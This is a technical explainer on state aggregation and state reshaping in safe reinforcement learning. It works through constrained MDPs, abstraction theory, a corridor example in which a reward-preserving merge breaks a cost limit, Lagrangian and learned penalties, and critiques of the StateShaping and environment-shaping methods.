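# State reshaping and state aggregation in safe reinforcement learning

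## What state aggregation, state reshaping and safe reinforcement learning are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent bases each action on a description of its situation, called the state, which engineers often simplify before learning starts. State aggregation merges several states into one, so that the agent treats them alike. State reshaping is the broader practice of transforming what the agent observes before it learns, using reward data, aggregation or both. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harmful events within a limit while earning its reward. Simplifying the state can make this harder, because engineers usually choose the simplification to increase reward, and it may discard details that matter for avoiding harm.

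### States, rewards and policies

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building with stairs. The state is the description that the robot bases its actions on, which here consists of its position, its battery charge and the parcels on board. An action is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward, turning or waiting. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and it usually depends partly on chance. On a wet floor, driving forward might move the robot to the next stretch of corridor with probability 0.9 and leave its wheels spinning with probability 0.1. The reward is a number that the robot receives after each action, such as 1 for handing over a parcel and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state.

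Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP). *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) writes it as five items: the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the rewards R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so it doesn't matter how the robot came to be in that corridor.

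The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

With γ = 0.9 and a dry floor, and counting only this parcel, the robot's state has value 1 at the recipient's desk, 0.9 one move away and 0.81 two moves away. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and Q* stands for its action values. A reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing T or R, so it has to estimate them, or the values themselves, from experience.

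### Adding a limit on cost

Nothing in this set-up covers a fall down the stairs. An engineer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall, but then the size of the penalty settles how many parcels a fall is worth, and it is hard to get that number right. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, give this difficulty as a reason to record safety in a signal of its own. The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as a frequent model for the whole field. A CMDP is an MDP with two additions, a cost C(s, a) and a limit d. Over a task of H steps, the problem is to find the policy π that achieves

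maximum E_π[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H]  subject to  E_π[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_H] ≤ d

where E_π is the average over everything that can happen under π. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a limit of d = 0.01 allows one fall per hundred delivery rounds on average. A safe policy is one that respects the limit, and the optimal safe policy is the one with the most expected reward among those.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy that meets it can still occasionally send a robot down the stairs, which is too lenient a standard for some harms. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for a stricter standard, under which the cost has to stay within bounds at every step. In its example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. The survey also separates methods that deliver a safe policy once training is over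 from methods that keep every policy safe during training. A robot that learns in a real building needs the second kind, because it can't fall safely as it could in a simulator.

Because of the limit, an optimal safe policy may also have to choose between actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. Simão and colleagues construct a small case in which an agent lands, with probability p, in a state where the only rewarding action also has a cost of 1. In every other state it can get its reward at no cost. Its best policy within the limit d is to take the costly action with probability d/p, which is one time in five for p = 0.5 and d = 0.1. The agent would break the limit if it always took the action, and would miss reward that the limit allows if it never did.

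### Merging states and averaging them

A state aggregation is a fixed map φ from the states of the full description, called ground states, to a smaller set of abstract states. For the robot, φ might replace a battery reading in whole percentage points with "low" or "not low" and leave the rest of the description unchanged. Given a policy on the abstract states, the robot in ground state s takes the action the policy assigns to φ(s), so it behaves identically in all ground states that share an abstract state.

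To plan with abstract states, the agent needs rewards and transition probabilities for them. Abel and colleagues obtain these by averaging. Each ground state s gets a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, and within each abstract state the weights sum to 1. For an abstract state x, with sums over the ground states s that φ maps to x:

R̄(x, a) = Σ_s w(s) R(s, a)

T̄(x, a, x′) = Σ_s w(s) × (probability that a leads from s to any ground state in x′)

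Simão and colleagues treat the cost in the same manner, C̄(x, a) = Σ_s w(s) C(s, a).

Suppose φ merges a dry stretch of corridor, where driving forward succeeds with probability 0.9, with a wet one, where it succeeds with probability 0.5. Equal weights give the merged stretch a success probability of 0.7, which is wrong for both. Weights of 0.8 for the dry stretch and 0.2 for the wet one give 0.82. The definition leaves the choice of weights open. When an agent estimates the abstract model from its own experience, the weights are in effect the shares of time it spent in each ground state, so a robot that changes its route also changes the model it learns.

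Averaging is the oldest method, but there are others. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents it alongside two alternatives: an interval model, which keeps a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and a model in the form of a two-player game. Merging can also break the Markov property. With equal weights, the robot has a 0.3 chance of slipping on the merged stretch. If it has just slipped there, it is probably on the wet part, and its chance of slipping again is about 0.43. The abstract state hasn't changed, so the robot's history now carries information that the state lacks. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024), which is about judging one policy from data that another policy produced, also points out that data passed through φ may no longer have the structure of an MDP.

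### Why engineers reduce states, and what reshaping adds

The main reason to aggregate states is their number. If the robot has 200 possible positions, 101 battery readings and ten parcels that are each on board or not, there are about 20.7 million states. With two battery levels there are 409,600. Abel and colleagues note that many learning algorithms need a number of samples that grows polynomially with the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of objects in the task. A coarser map spreads the same experience over fewer states, so each estimate rests on more data, but the estimates describe a cruder model. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of φ as a trade-off between the low estimation error of coarse maps and the low approximation error of fine ones.

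Merging states also lets an agent use what it learned in one state when it meets a similar one. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, describes state abstraction as treating similar states as equivalent, which may simplify both planning and generalisation. A robot that has learned to cross one empty corridor need not learn to cross the next from scratch. Merging also helps with sensor noise. A rangefinder may report 2.97 metres and then 3.02 metres from the same spot, and an agent that treated these readings as different states would have to learn what to do in each separately.

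State reshaping covers merging of this kind and also gentler transformations, such as rescaling. An engineer might use reward data to find which readings are associated with differences in reward, then stretch the scale of those readings and compress the others. A compressed reading is still present, unlike a distinction that φ has erased, but it is harder to use for a learner that generalises between nearby points. Reward shaping, despite its similar name, leaves the state alone and changes the reward signal to make learning faster, for instance by adding 0.01 for every metre the robot gets closer to the recipient. State augmentation does the opposite of aggregation by adding information to the state. Some safety methods use it to include how much of the cost limit remains.

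### Which merges keep the best policy

By the early 2000s researchers had proposed many rules for when two states are alike enough to merge. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put them into one scheme of five kinds. The same three researchers restate the scheme and its main results in a short companion paper: Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list what each kind preserves, whether the optimal policy of the abstract model is also optimal in the full one, and how Q-learning fares. (Q-learning is a standard algorithm that corrects its estimate of an action's value after every step.)

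| What the aggregation preserves | Merged ground states must share | Is the optimal abstract policy optimal in the full MDP? | Q-learning on the abstract states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | each action's reward and its chances of reaching each abstract state | Yes | Finds an optimal policy |
| All action values | the value of each action under every policy | Yes | Finds an optimal policy |
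| The optimal action values | Q* for each action | Yes | Finds an optimal policy |
| The optimal action and its value | the best action and what it is worth | Yes | Gives an optimal policy, but the values may not settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed while it learns |
| Only the optimal action | the best action | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

The failure in the last row can occur even though all the merged states have the same best action, because the robot can make the wrong choice one step earlier, when deciding which of those states to go to. Suppose the robot is in a lift. A delivery upstairs is worth 1, a delivery downstairs is worth 0.2, and the ride down earns an extra 0.1 because it is short. The best action on both landings is to drive forward, so this kind of aggregation may merge them. With equal weights, driving forward from the merged landing is worth 0.6.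 Leaving discounting aside, the abstract model therefore values the ride down at 0.7 and the ride up at 0.6, so the robot goes down and collects 0.3 when it could have had 1.

Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show how much information the coarser kinds of aggregation discard. Its state has a horizontal and a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, at a penalty that grows with the current colour. An aggregation that preserves the optimal action values has to keep the colour, because the penalty affects that action's value. An aggregation that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, because no optimal policy takes that action. This loses the size of the penalty, which an agent doesn't need if it plans correctly and its only goal is reward.

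States rarely agree exactly in practice, so Abel and colleagues allow φ to merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. They prove that the policy from the abstract model then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy's value can exceed 10. An ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, but an ε of 0.05 raises the bound to 10, which is uninformative because no policy could lose more than that anyway.

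All these conditions and theorems are about reward and use MDPs with no cost signal, so a merge can satisfy any row of the table regardless of its effect on costs. Simão and colleagues first defined cost-preserving aggregation, a version of the whole-model condition with cost in place of reward, in *AlwaysSafe*, fifteen years after the original scheme.

### Two meanings of "safe abstraction"

The older literature uses the word "safe" in a sense that safety researchers will probably misread. In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) looked for safe state abstractions that let an agent ignore whatever is irrelevant to its current decision. In their setting, a programmer writes part of the agent's program and leaves some choices open for learning. An abstraction is safe if the agent can still learn the policy with the highest reward among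 those that fit the program. Walsh and colleagues use the word similarly when they keep a feature for a new task if any earlier task needed it, and call this the "safe" way to settle disagreements.

An abstraction can be safe in this sense and still hide the stairs, if the stairs don't affect the reward. In safe reinforcement learning, "safe" refers to the cost limit, so an abstraction would be safe only if it helped the agent stay within that limit, and neither kind of safety implies the other.

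For any reduced description, the first question is whether the optimal safe policy can be expressed on the abstract states. If that policy slows the robot beside the stairs and drives it at full speed elsewhere, and φ merges the two places, no amount of training will recover it. The second question is whether the reduced model represents the cost correctly. Either can be true without the other. Simão and colleagues note that a policy computed on their cost-preserving abstract states is safe but may fall short of the best reward. If instead the optimal safe policy is expressible but the averaged costs are wrong, the agent may reject that policy as too dangerous or prefer one that breaks the limit. The third question is how safety was measured, if it was. Some experiments count violations throughout training, and others count them only in the finished policy. Many papers on aggregation report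 only reward and learning speed, which don't show how often the robot fell.

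## A two-state example in which reward is preserved and safety is lost

A merge can keep everything relevant to reward and still ruin the best safe policy, even with only two states and one decision. The example below is invented for illustration, and its numbers are calculated rather than taken from an experiment.

Once per round, the parcel robot comes to a narrow corridor. The corridor is empty in state u and has a person standing in it in state v, and the two states are equally likely. If the robot goes, it delivers its parcel and earns a reward of 1 in either state. Going has a cost of 0 in u and 1 in v, because in v the robot knocks into the person. Waiting has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The round ends after either action. The limit on expected cost is 0.05 per round, or an average of one collision in twenty rounds.

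If reward is the only standard, merging u and v loses nothing. Each action earns the same reward in both states and ends the round. The states therefore pass the whole-model test, the strictest in Li, Walsh and Littman's scheme, and so pass all the looser tests too.

### Three solutions to the same problem

Let p_u and p_v be the probabilities that the robot goes in u and in v. Its expected reward is 0.5p_u + 0.5p_v and its expected cost is 0.5p_v. Going in u has no cost, so p_u should be 1. The limit requires 0.5p_v ≤ 0.05, so p_v can be at most 0.1. The optimal safe policy has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

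After the merge, the robot must use a single probability p in both states. The expected reward is p and the expected cost is 0.5p, so the limit again allows p to be at most 0.1, and the expected reward is now 0.10. The robot is as safe as before, but it turns down nine in ten harmless deliveries because it can't tell them from the harmful ones.

That calculation used the correct weights. Suppose instead the engineer took the weights from logs of night rounds, when people rarely stood in the corridor and v made up only 5% of visits. The estimated cost of going is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which is exactly the limit, so the robot always goes, even during the day, when someone is in the corridor every second round.

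| | Goes in u | Goes in v | Reward | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states | 100% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Merged, correct weights | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Merged, v at 5% of visits | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The true cost in the last row is ten times the limit, although the robot's own figures put it within the limit. Smaller errors in the weights cause smaller violations. If v made up a quarter of the logged visits, the robot would go 20% of the time and its true cost would be 0.10, twice the limit. An error in the other direction is safe but wasteful. If v made up 80% of visits, the robot would go only about 6% of the time.

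The merge is only partly to blame. A robot that kept u and v apart but took its frequencies from the same night logs would also go every time, because it would estimate that policy's expected cost at 0.05. But with separate states, the robot can count how often v occurs while it waits and correct its estimate before it hits anyone. With merged states, every round looks the same until the robot goes, so collisions are the only evidence that the logs were wrong.

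Merging the states also loses more reward when the limit is stricter. For a limit d of up to 0.5, the robot earns 0.5 + d with separate states and 2d with merged states and correct weights, a gap of 0.5 − d. The gap vanishes at d = 0.5 because the limit allows the robot to go every time. It is largest at d = 0, where the robot still makes every delivery through an empty corridor if the states are separate but never moves if they are merged.

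### Why the best safe policy is partly random

The optimal safe policy chooses to go in v one time in ten, knocking into somebody, because every safe policy without a random choice earns less. With separate states, there are four policies that make a definite choice in each state. Always waiting earns 0 and costs 0. Going only in u earns 0.5 and costs 0. Going only in v earns 0.5 and costs 0.5, and always going earns 1 and costs 0.5. The best of these within the limit earns 0.5. A robot that follows "go only in u" with probability 0.9 and "always go" with probability 0.1 earns 0.55 at a cost of exactly 0.05.

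The same thing happens in larger problems. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. Without a cost limit, some corner is always optimal. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners along its original edges, and each new corner is a mixture of the two policies at the ends of its edge.

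This also limits how much randomness the agent needs. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a theorem, based on Altman's 1999 results, that some optimal policy has no more random actions than there are constraints. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves a related result for continuous-time problems, where a mixture of N + 1 stationary policies (those whose choice depends only on the current state) can be optimal under N constraints. The corridor has one constraint, and its solution mixes two policies.

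Under a stricter kind of limit, the policy does not need to be random. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which concerns agents that observe only part of their situation, proves that a deterministic policy can be optimal if the limit has to hold again after every possible history. In the corridor, a coin toss in v leads to one history in which the robot waited and another in which it has already incurred a cost of 1. If past costs count, the second history alone breaks the limit, however rarely it occurs. The robot must then always wait in v, and it earns 0.5.

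Merging interferes with randomisation because the robot has to use the same probabilities in u and v. The 10% chance suits v, where each trip uses up the allowance, but there is no reason for it in u. If the robot's software can't randomise, the merged robot has to wait every time and earns nothing, while a robot that keeps the states separate earns 0.5.

### Moving the cost into the reward

The engineer could have put safety into the reward from the start. The robot would then learn from r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost, and the merging test would use the same signal. In the corridor, this keeps the states separate for any positive λ, because going is worth 1 in u and 1 − λ in v.

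No value of the penalty weight λ makes going in v 10% of the time the only optimal choice. When λ is below 1, going in v still increases the penalised reward, so the robot always goes, at a true cost of 0.5. When λ is above 1, the robot never goes in v and receives a reward of 0.5. At λ = 1, going and waiting in v give the same penalised reward, so going 10% of the time is optimal, but so is any other percentage.

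λ = 1 also exposes a second problem. Add a state w, in which the corridor is empty but the recipient is out, so that going earns 0 and costs 0. On reward alone, v and w are different, because going earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. With λ = 1, going in v is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as in w, and waiting is worth 0 in both. The test therefore merges a state in which the robot hits somebody with a state in which nothing happens. Here the penalty has caused a merge that reward alone would have prevented. With λ = 2, going is worth −1 in v and 0 in w, so the states stay apart.

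That merge doesn't reduce the robot's reward, because the robot gains nothing by going in w. It would if a return parcel at the far end of the corridor added 0.5 to the reward in both states. Going then earns 1.5 at a cost of 1 in v, and 0.5 at no cost in w, so with λ = 1 both come to 0.5 and the test merges them again. Suppose v and w are equally likely and the limit is still 0.05. A robot that can tell them apart always goes in w and goes 10% of the time in v, for a reward of 0.325. With merged states and correct weights, it goes 10% of the time in both and earns 0.10.

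A standard method would look for λ = 1 in the original corridor, so this result is not due to an unlucky choice of λ. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training until the expected cost meets the limit. When the optimal safe policy randomises between two actions, the right λ makes those actions equally good. In v, a collision with a delivery then has the same penalised value as standing still. Tuning λ therefore removes a difference between harmful and harmless behaviour that the merging test might have needed. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) object to Lagrangian methods for a different reason, which is that they require intricate reward engineering and parameter tuning.

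More generally, two outcomes tie whenever their difference in reward is λ times their difference in cost. If single-step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every cost is either 0 or 1, then any λ above 1 rules out a tie between a harmful step and a harmless one. Graded costs make such ties possible again. For example, at λ = 2, an extra reward of 0.2 offsets a light bump with a cost of 0.1.

### Penalties that the agent learns

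If a small λ is the trouble, a large one might be the cure, and several methods calculate how large it has to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap: once the agent is in it, it stays there and receives −C at every step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to the trap within H steps. Before that, the agent can collect at most r_max per step, whereas a safe action guarantees at least r_min per step for ever. The safe action is better if

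C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if the trap closes within 10 steps, and about 193 if it can take 50. A later penalty must be larger because discounting shrinks it more.

An engineer may not know H, and an excessive penalty has its own drawback. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, point out that too small a penalty may lead to unsafe behaviour and too large a one may lengthen training. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe whatever the task rewards are. "Safe" here means that the agent reaches unsafe end states with the lowest possible probability, which is a different standard from an expected-cost limit. They prove bounds on the penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter D is, roughly, the longest time an episode can be expected to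 last. The controllability C is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of an unsafe ending. The conservative bound replaces the reward for an unsafe ending with

(R_min − R_max) × D/C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. They also prove that estimating the exact Minmax penalty is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. Their algorithm therefore estimates a conservative penalty from the values the agent is learning anyway. In a grid world with lava, a Q-learning agent with this penalty took the short route or the long one depending on how often its moves slipped. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the method learned safer policies than the baselines.

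The conference version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), keeps only the practical part. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated and uses their difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. The rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no setting to tune. The evidence is experimental, from continuous control tasks, and the abstract mentions no guarantee.

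Neither work is about aggregation, but we can apply their penalties to the corridor. With separate states, D and C are both 1, so the conservative bound sets the reward for a collision to −1. The robot goes in u, waits in v and earns 0.5. This is slightly less than the 0.55 possible under the limit, because the method is designed to prevent all avoidable collisions. (Nangue Tasse and colleagues observe that many earlier experiments allowed a total cost as high as 25.) If the engineer applies the penalty before the merging test, going is worth 1 in u and −1 in v, so the two states stay separate.

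Now suppose the merge comes first, with v at 5% of visits. In the merged model, going raises the probability of a collision by only 0.05, so C is 0.05 and the conservative bound becomes −20. Going is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−20) = −0.05, so the robot always waits, which is safe but earns nothing. Under the simpler rule of 2026, the difference between the highest and lowest estimates would be about 1, because waiting is worth 0 and going is worth at most about 1. Going would then be worth about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the robot would go every time and hit somebody every second round by day.

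Even when a penalty is added before the test, reward can offset it if outcomes are random. Suppose going in some state earns 1 with probability 0.95 and brings a penalty of −1 with probability 0.05. Its expected value is 0.9, the same as that of a harmless errand in another state. A test that compares action values would merge the two states, and the robot could no longer be more careful in the risky one. Learned penalties are a good way to set how heavily an agent weighs a violation, but they can't restore a distinction that the state has lost, and they don't reliably stop a value-based test from removing one.

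### What a bound on lost reward leaves open

Abel and colleagues prove that merging states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, which looks like a possible safeguard. They first show that the action values in the abstract model differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent that picks the best action by the abstract values can misjudge both the action it chooses and the one it passes over, so a single choice loses at most twice that, 2ε/(1 − γ). Since the agent may repeat the mistake at every step, the losses add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much.

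In the corridor, ε is 0, so the theorem implies that merging the states loses no reward. This holds for an agent without a cost limit, which goes every time and earns 1 with or without the merge. But the merge reduces the optimal safe policy's reward from 0.55 to 0.10. The theorem covers only the best unrestricted policies, which the cost limit rules out here.

The bound also holds for any choice of weights, but the night logs are an example of why the same isn't true for cost. When all the merged values lie within ε of each other, any weighted average of them is within ε of each one, so the weights hardly matter. The cost of going is 0 in u and 1 in v, so the average can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the robot's estimate can be 0.5 or 0.05 depending only on the weights.

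Abel and colleagues tested their method on Minefield, a 10-by-4 grid with five randomly placed mines. Moving up from the top row earns 1, stepping on a mine earns 0, and every other move earns 0.2. As they increased ε, the number of abstract states fell while the agent's reward stayed very nearly optimal. The theorem does not explain this result at one setting, ε = 0.5 with γ = 0.95, where it allows a loss of 400 although no policy can be worth more than 20. A mine reduces the immediate reward by only 0.2, well below this ε, so the method could group two squares that differ only in whether the next square holds a mine. The experiments report the number of abstract states and the value of the starting state, but not how often the agent stepped on a mine, which would have measured safety.

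A matching bound on cost would need a different test for merging states. The test has to hold for whatever policy the agent adopts, so it must compare immediate costs and the probabilities of reaching each abstract state. Comparing optimal cost values isn't enough, because they assume the agent minimises cost from its next step onwards, and an agent seeking reward will act differently. For example, two states may both offer a harmless way out, while only one also offers a higher-reward shortcut through a crowd.

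Suppose that, for every action, merged states differ by at most ε_c in cost, and that their chances of reaching the abstract states differ by at most δ in total. Suppose also that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the cost that the abstract model predicts for any policy on the abstract states is then wrong by at most

Hε_c + δH(H − 1)/4

The first term adds up the errors in each step's cost. The second accounts for the cost the agent may incur in the remaining steps if it reaches a state the model didn't predict. To guarantee that the limit is met, an engineer would subtract the sum of the two terms from it before planning. For u and v the sum is 1, the highest possible cost, so subtracting it would give no useful guarantee, and the test would correctly indicate that the two states shouldn't be merged.

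Over 100 steps with a limit of 0.05, a cost difference of 0.0005 per step uses up the entire limit, even with δ = 0. If the costs agree exactly, δ can be at most about 0.00002. Abel and colleagues' reward bound is similarly loose when states are merged by similar rewards and transitions. It is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, this is about 900 times looser than the bound for similar action values. The cost-preserving aggregation of Simão and colleagues avoids such error terms because it merges only states that agree exactly.

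## Using reward data to change the states or the rewards before learning: StateShaping and environment shaping

In the corridor example, an engineer merged two states by hand. An algorithm can make the same kind of merge automatically if it builds its states from reward data. *Towards a Pretrained Model for Restless Bandits via Multi-arm Generalization* (Zhao, Behari and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that does this, called PreFeRMAB. It divides a limited budget among many people or places, a problem known as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each arm is a person or place with its own small MDP, and "restless" means that the arm's state keeps changing even when the model does nothing for it. In every round, the model picks an action for each arm while keeping the total cost within the budget. The paper's test problems include encouraging mothers to engage with automated health messages,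 and distributing face masks or messages about distancing among regions in an epidemic.

### How StateShaping rescales an observation

An arm's state is often a continuous quantity, such as how closely a patient keeps to a treatment. Engineers usually sort such quantities into a few hand-made bins, which Zhao and colleagues say discards information. Feeding raw observations to the network can also give poor results when the reward is a nonlinear function of the state. Zhao and colleagues propose a subroutine called StateShaping to address these problems.

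The routine collects pairs of observations and rewards during training and fits a curve r̂(s), which estimates the reward at each observation s. The user chooses between two estimators. Isotonic regression finds the closest fit among all curves that never fall as s rises. Nearest-neighbour regression averages the rewards of the recorded observations closest to s. Using the lowest and highest recorded values of both quantities, the routine then replaces s with

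s̄ = (r̂(s) − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) × (s_max − s_min)

This makes the reward a linear function of s̄. The policy network receives s̄ instead of s, but the simulator still uses s to compute what happens next. The routine updates its curve as more data come in. Its key assumption is that reward increases with the raw observation, which Zhao and colleagues regard as common in such problems.

They tested the routine on 21 arms with a budget of 7. Each arm's state lies between 0 and 1. With help it rises by 0.1 to 0.5 per round on average, depending on the arm, and without help it falls by 0.1 to 0.5, with random noise in both cases. The table gives the average reward per arm after 30 epochs of training, measured on arms not used in training.

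| | Reward min(2s, 1) | Reward min(e^s − 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1.03 ± 0.32 | 0.71 ± 0.26 |
| Random actions | 4.18 ± 0.45 | 3.40 ± 0.43 |
| PreFeRMAB on raw observations | 4.50 ± 0.39 | 3.80 ± 0.35 |
| PreFeRMAB with StateShaping | 5.28 ± 0.55 | 4.38 ± 0.55 |

StateShaping increased the average reward over 50 trials by 17% in one setting and 15% in the other, but the error ranges overlap in both. The importance of this overlap depends on what the ranges measure. If they are standard deviations of single trials, the 17% gain (from 4.50 to 5.28) is about eight standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. If they already give the uncertainty of the average, the gain is only slightly larger than the combined error, and the evidence is weak.

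### What the rescaling merges

The experiments record reward and no safety cost, so the effect on safety has to be derived from the formula. With the reward min(2s, 1), both s and r run from 0 to 1, and the formula reduces to s̄ = min(2s, 1). An observation of 0.2 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.6, so the routine stretches the lower half of the scale. But 0.5, 0.8 and 1 all become 1. Zhao and colleagues intend this. They illustrate the routine with a reward that levels off at 0.5, and explain that it maps all raw observations from 0.5 to 1 to abstract state 1. With the exponential reward, all observations above about 0.69 become a single state. The routine therefore aggregates states wherever the reward is flat, and it discards information as the hand-made bins do.

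Suppose s is the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood. The benefit levels off at 0.5, and the drug becomes toxic above 0.8. A dose raises the concentration by 0.1 on average and skipping it lowers the concentration by 0.1, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, as in the paper's simulations. A patient at 0.5 who takes a dose has a 16% chance of a toxic level in the next round. A patient at 0.9 has an 84% chance with a dose and a 50% chance without one. A policy based on the actual concentration can treat the first patient and let the second recover. StateShaping changes both concentrations to 1, so if the patients respond to the drug in the same way, the network must give them the same chance of a dose.

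The merge can also lose reward, because the routine compares only immediate rewards. For example, two arms might each fall by 0.3 per round without help, with one now at 0.95 and the other at 0.55. Ignoring noise, the first falls to 0.65 and still earns the full reward of 1, while the second falls to 0.25 and earns 0.5. A model with enough budget for one arm should help the second, but StateShaping gives it the same state for both. The merge therefore fails even the tests for preserving reward in Li, Walsh and Littman's scheme. The routine still increased reward in the experiments, probably because it made learning easier. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and 30 epochs may not have been enough for them to learn the shape of the reward curve without the merge.

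Running the same routine on cost data and passing both results to the network would only partly fix this. In the drug example, the second number would be 0 up to a concentration of 0.8 and 1 above it, so the network could identify patients who are already at a toxic level but not those about to reach it. Patients at 0.55 and 0.75 would both have a reward reading of 1 and a cost reading of 0, although a dose would bring the first to a toxic level 23% of the time and the second 60% of the time. Giving the network the raw observation alongside s̄ would be safer, because no distinction would be lost and the reward would still be linear in one of the inputs.

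### When the reward includes a penalty for harm

Another possible repair is to put the harm into the reward, so that the curve r̂ reflects it. This violates the assumption that reward increases with the observation, and the result then depends on the estimator. Suppose the observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward is min(2s, 1) up to 0.8 and 0 above that. Isotonic regression can't fit a curve that falls, so it averages the low rewards above 0.8 with the higher rewards just below. The best fit rises until s ≈ 0.33 and then stays flat at about 0.66. The routine now merges everything above 0.33, rather than everything above 0.5 as it did without the penalty, and the merged state still includes the toxic range. A heavier penalty makes this worse. If the reward above 0.8 is −1, the flat part begins at about 0.19.

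Nearest-neighbour regression can fit the drop, but then the size of the penalty matters, as it did in the corridor. If the reward above 0.8 is 0, patients at a toxic level get the same reading, 0, as patients with no drug in their blood, who need a dose most. If the reward above 0.8 is −1, patients at a toxic level still get 0, but those with no drug in their blood get 0.5.

### Why the budget limit doesn't protect anyone

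PreFeRMAB does respect one limit, the budget. During training, a second network sets a penalty λ on each unit of spending, which discourages expensive actions without ruling them out. Once the model is in use, a separate step enforces the budget by selecting actions in order of the probability the policy network gives them, highest first, until the budget is spent.

This works because the price of an action is known in advance and doesn't depend on the arm's hidden condition. The same step couldn't enforce a limit on toxic doses, because it uses the network's probabilities, which are the same for a patient at 0.5 and an otherwise identical patient at 0.9. If each dose has a price of 1, a budget of 7 ensures that at most seven patients get one, but all seven could be at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues write in their ethical statement that the domains they studied don't raise concerns about unsafe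 exploration, but that anyone who extends the method to more extreme environments would need a robust approach to training.

### Changing the environment to suit an abstract policy

StateShaping changes what the agent observes but not its rewards. In *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2020), the agent keeps the full description of its state but trains in an altered environment whose rewards and transition probabilities come from an aggregated version of the problem. This is intended to speed up learning when rewards are rare or noisy.

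The method starts from two pieces of expert knowledge. One is an aggregation φ. The other is a policy π_φ on the abstract states that comes within ε_V of the best possible value in the original environment. The expert then builds an abstract model whose rewards and transition probabilities are as close as possible to the original ones, and adjusts it until π_φ is its only optimal policy. In every abstract state x, the action that π_φ chooses must beat every other action a by a margin δ:

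Q*(x, π_φ(x)) ≥ Q*(x, a) + δ

The techniques for this adjustment come from research on poisoning attacks, in which an adversary changes an agent's rewards so that the agent learns a policy the adversary has chosen. Finally, the expert maps the adjusted model back to the ground states. Each ground state receives the reward of its abstract state, and a transition into an abstract state leads to each of its ground states with equal probability.

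Kamalaruban and colleagues state a guarantee for this construction. If the agent learns a policy within ε of the optimum in the altered environment, that policy loses at most

ε_V + (R_max/(1 − γ)) × ε/δ

in the original one, where R_max is the highest reward for a single step. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, an ε of 0.001 contributes a loss of 1. A larger margin tightens the bound, but it also requires larger changes to the environment.

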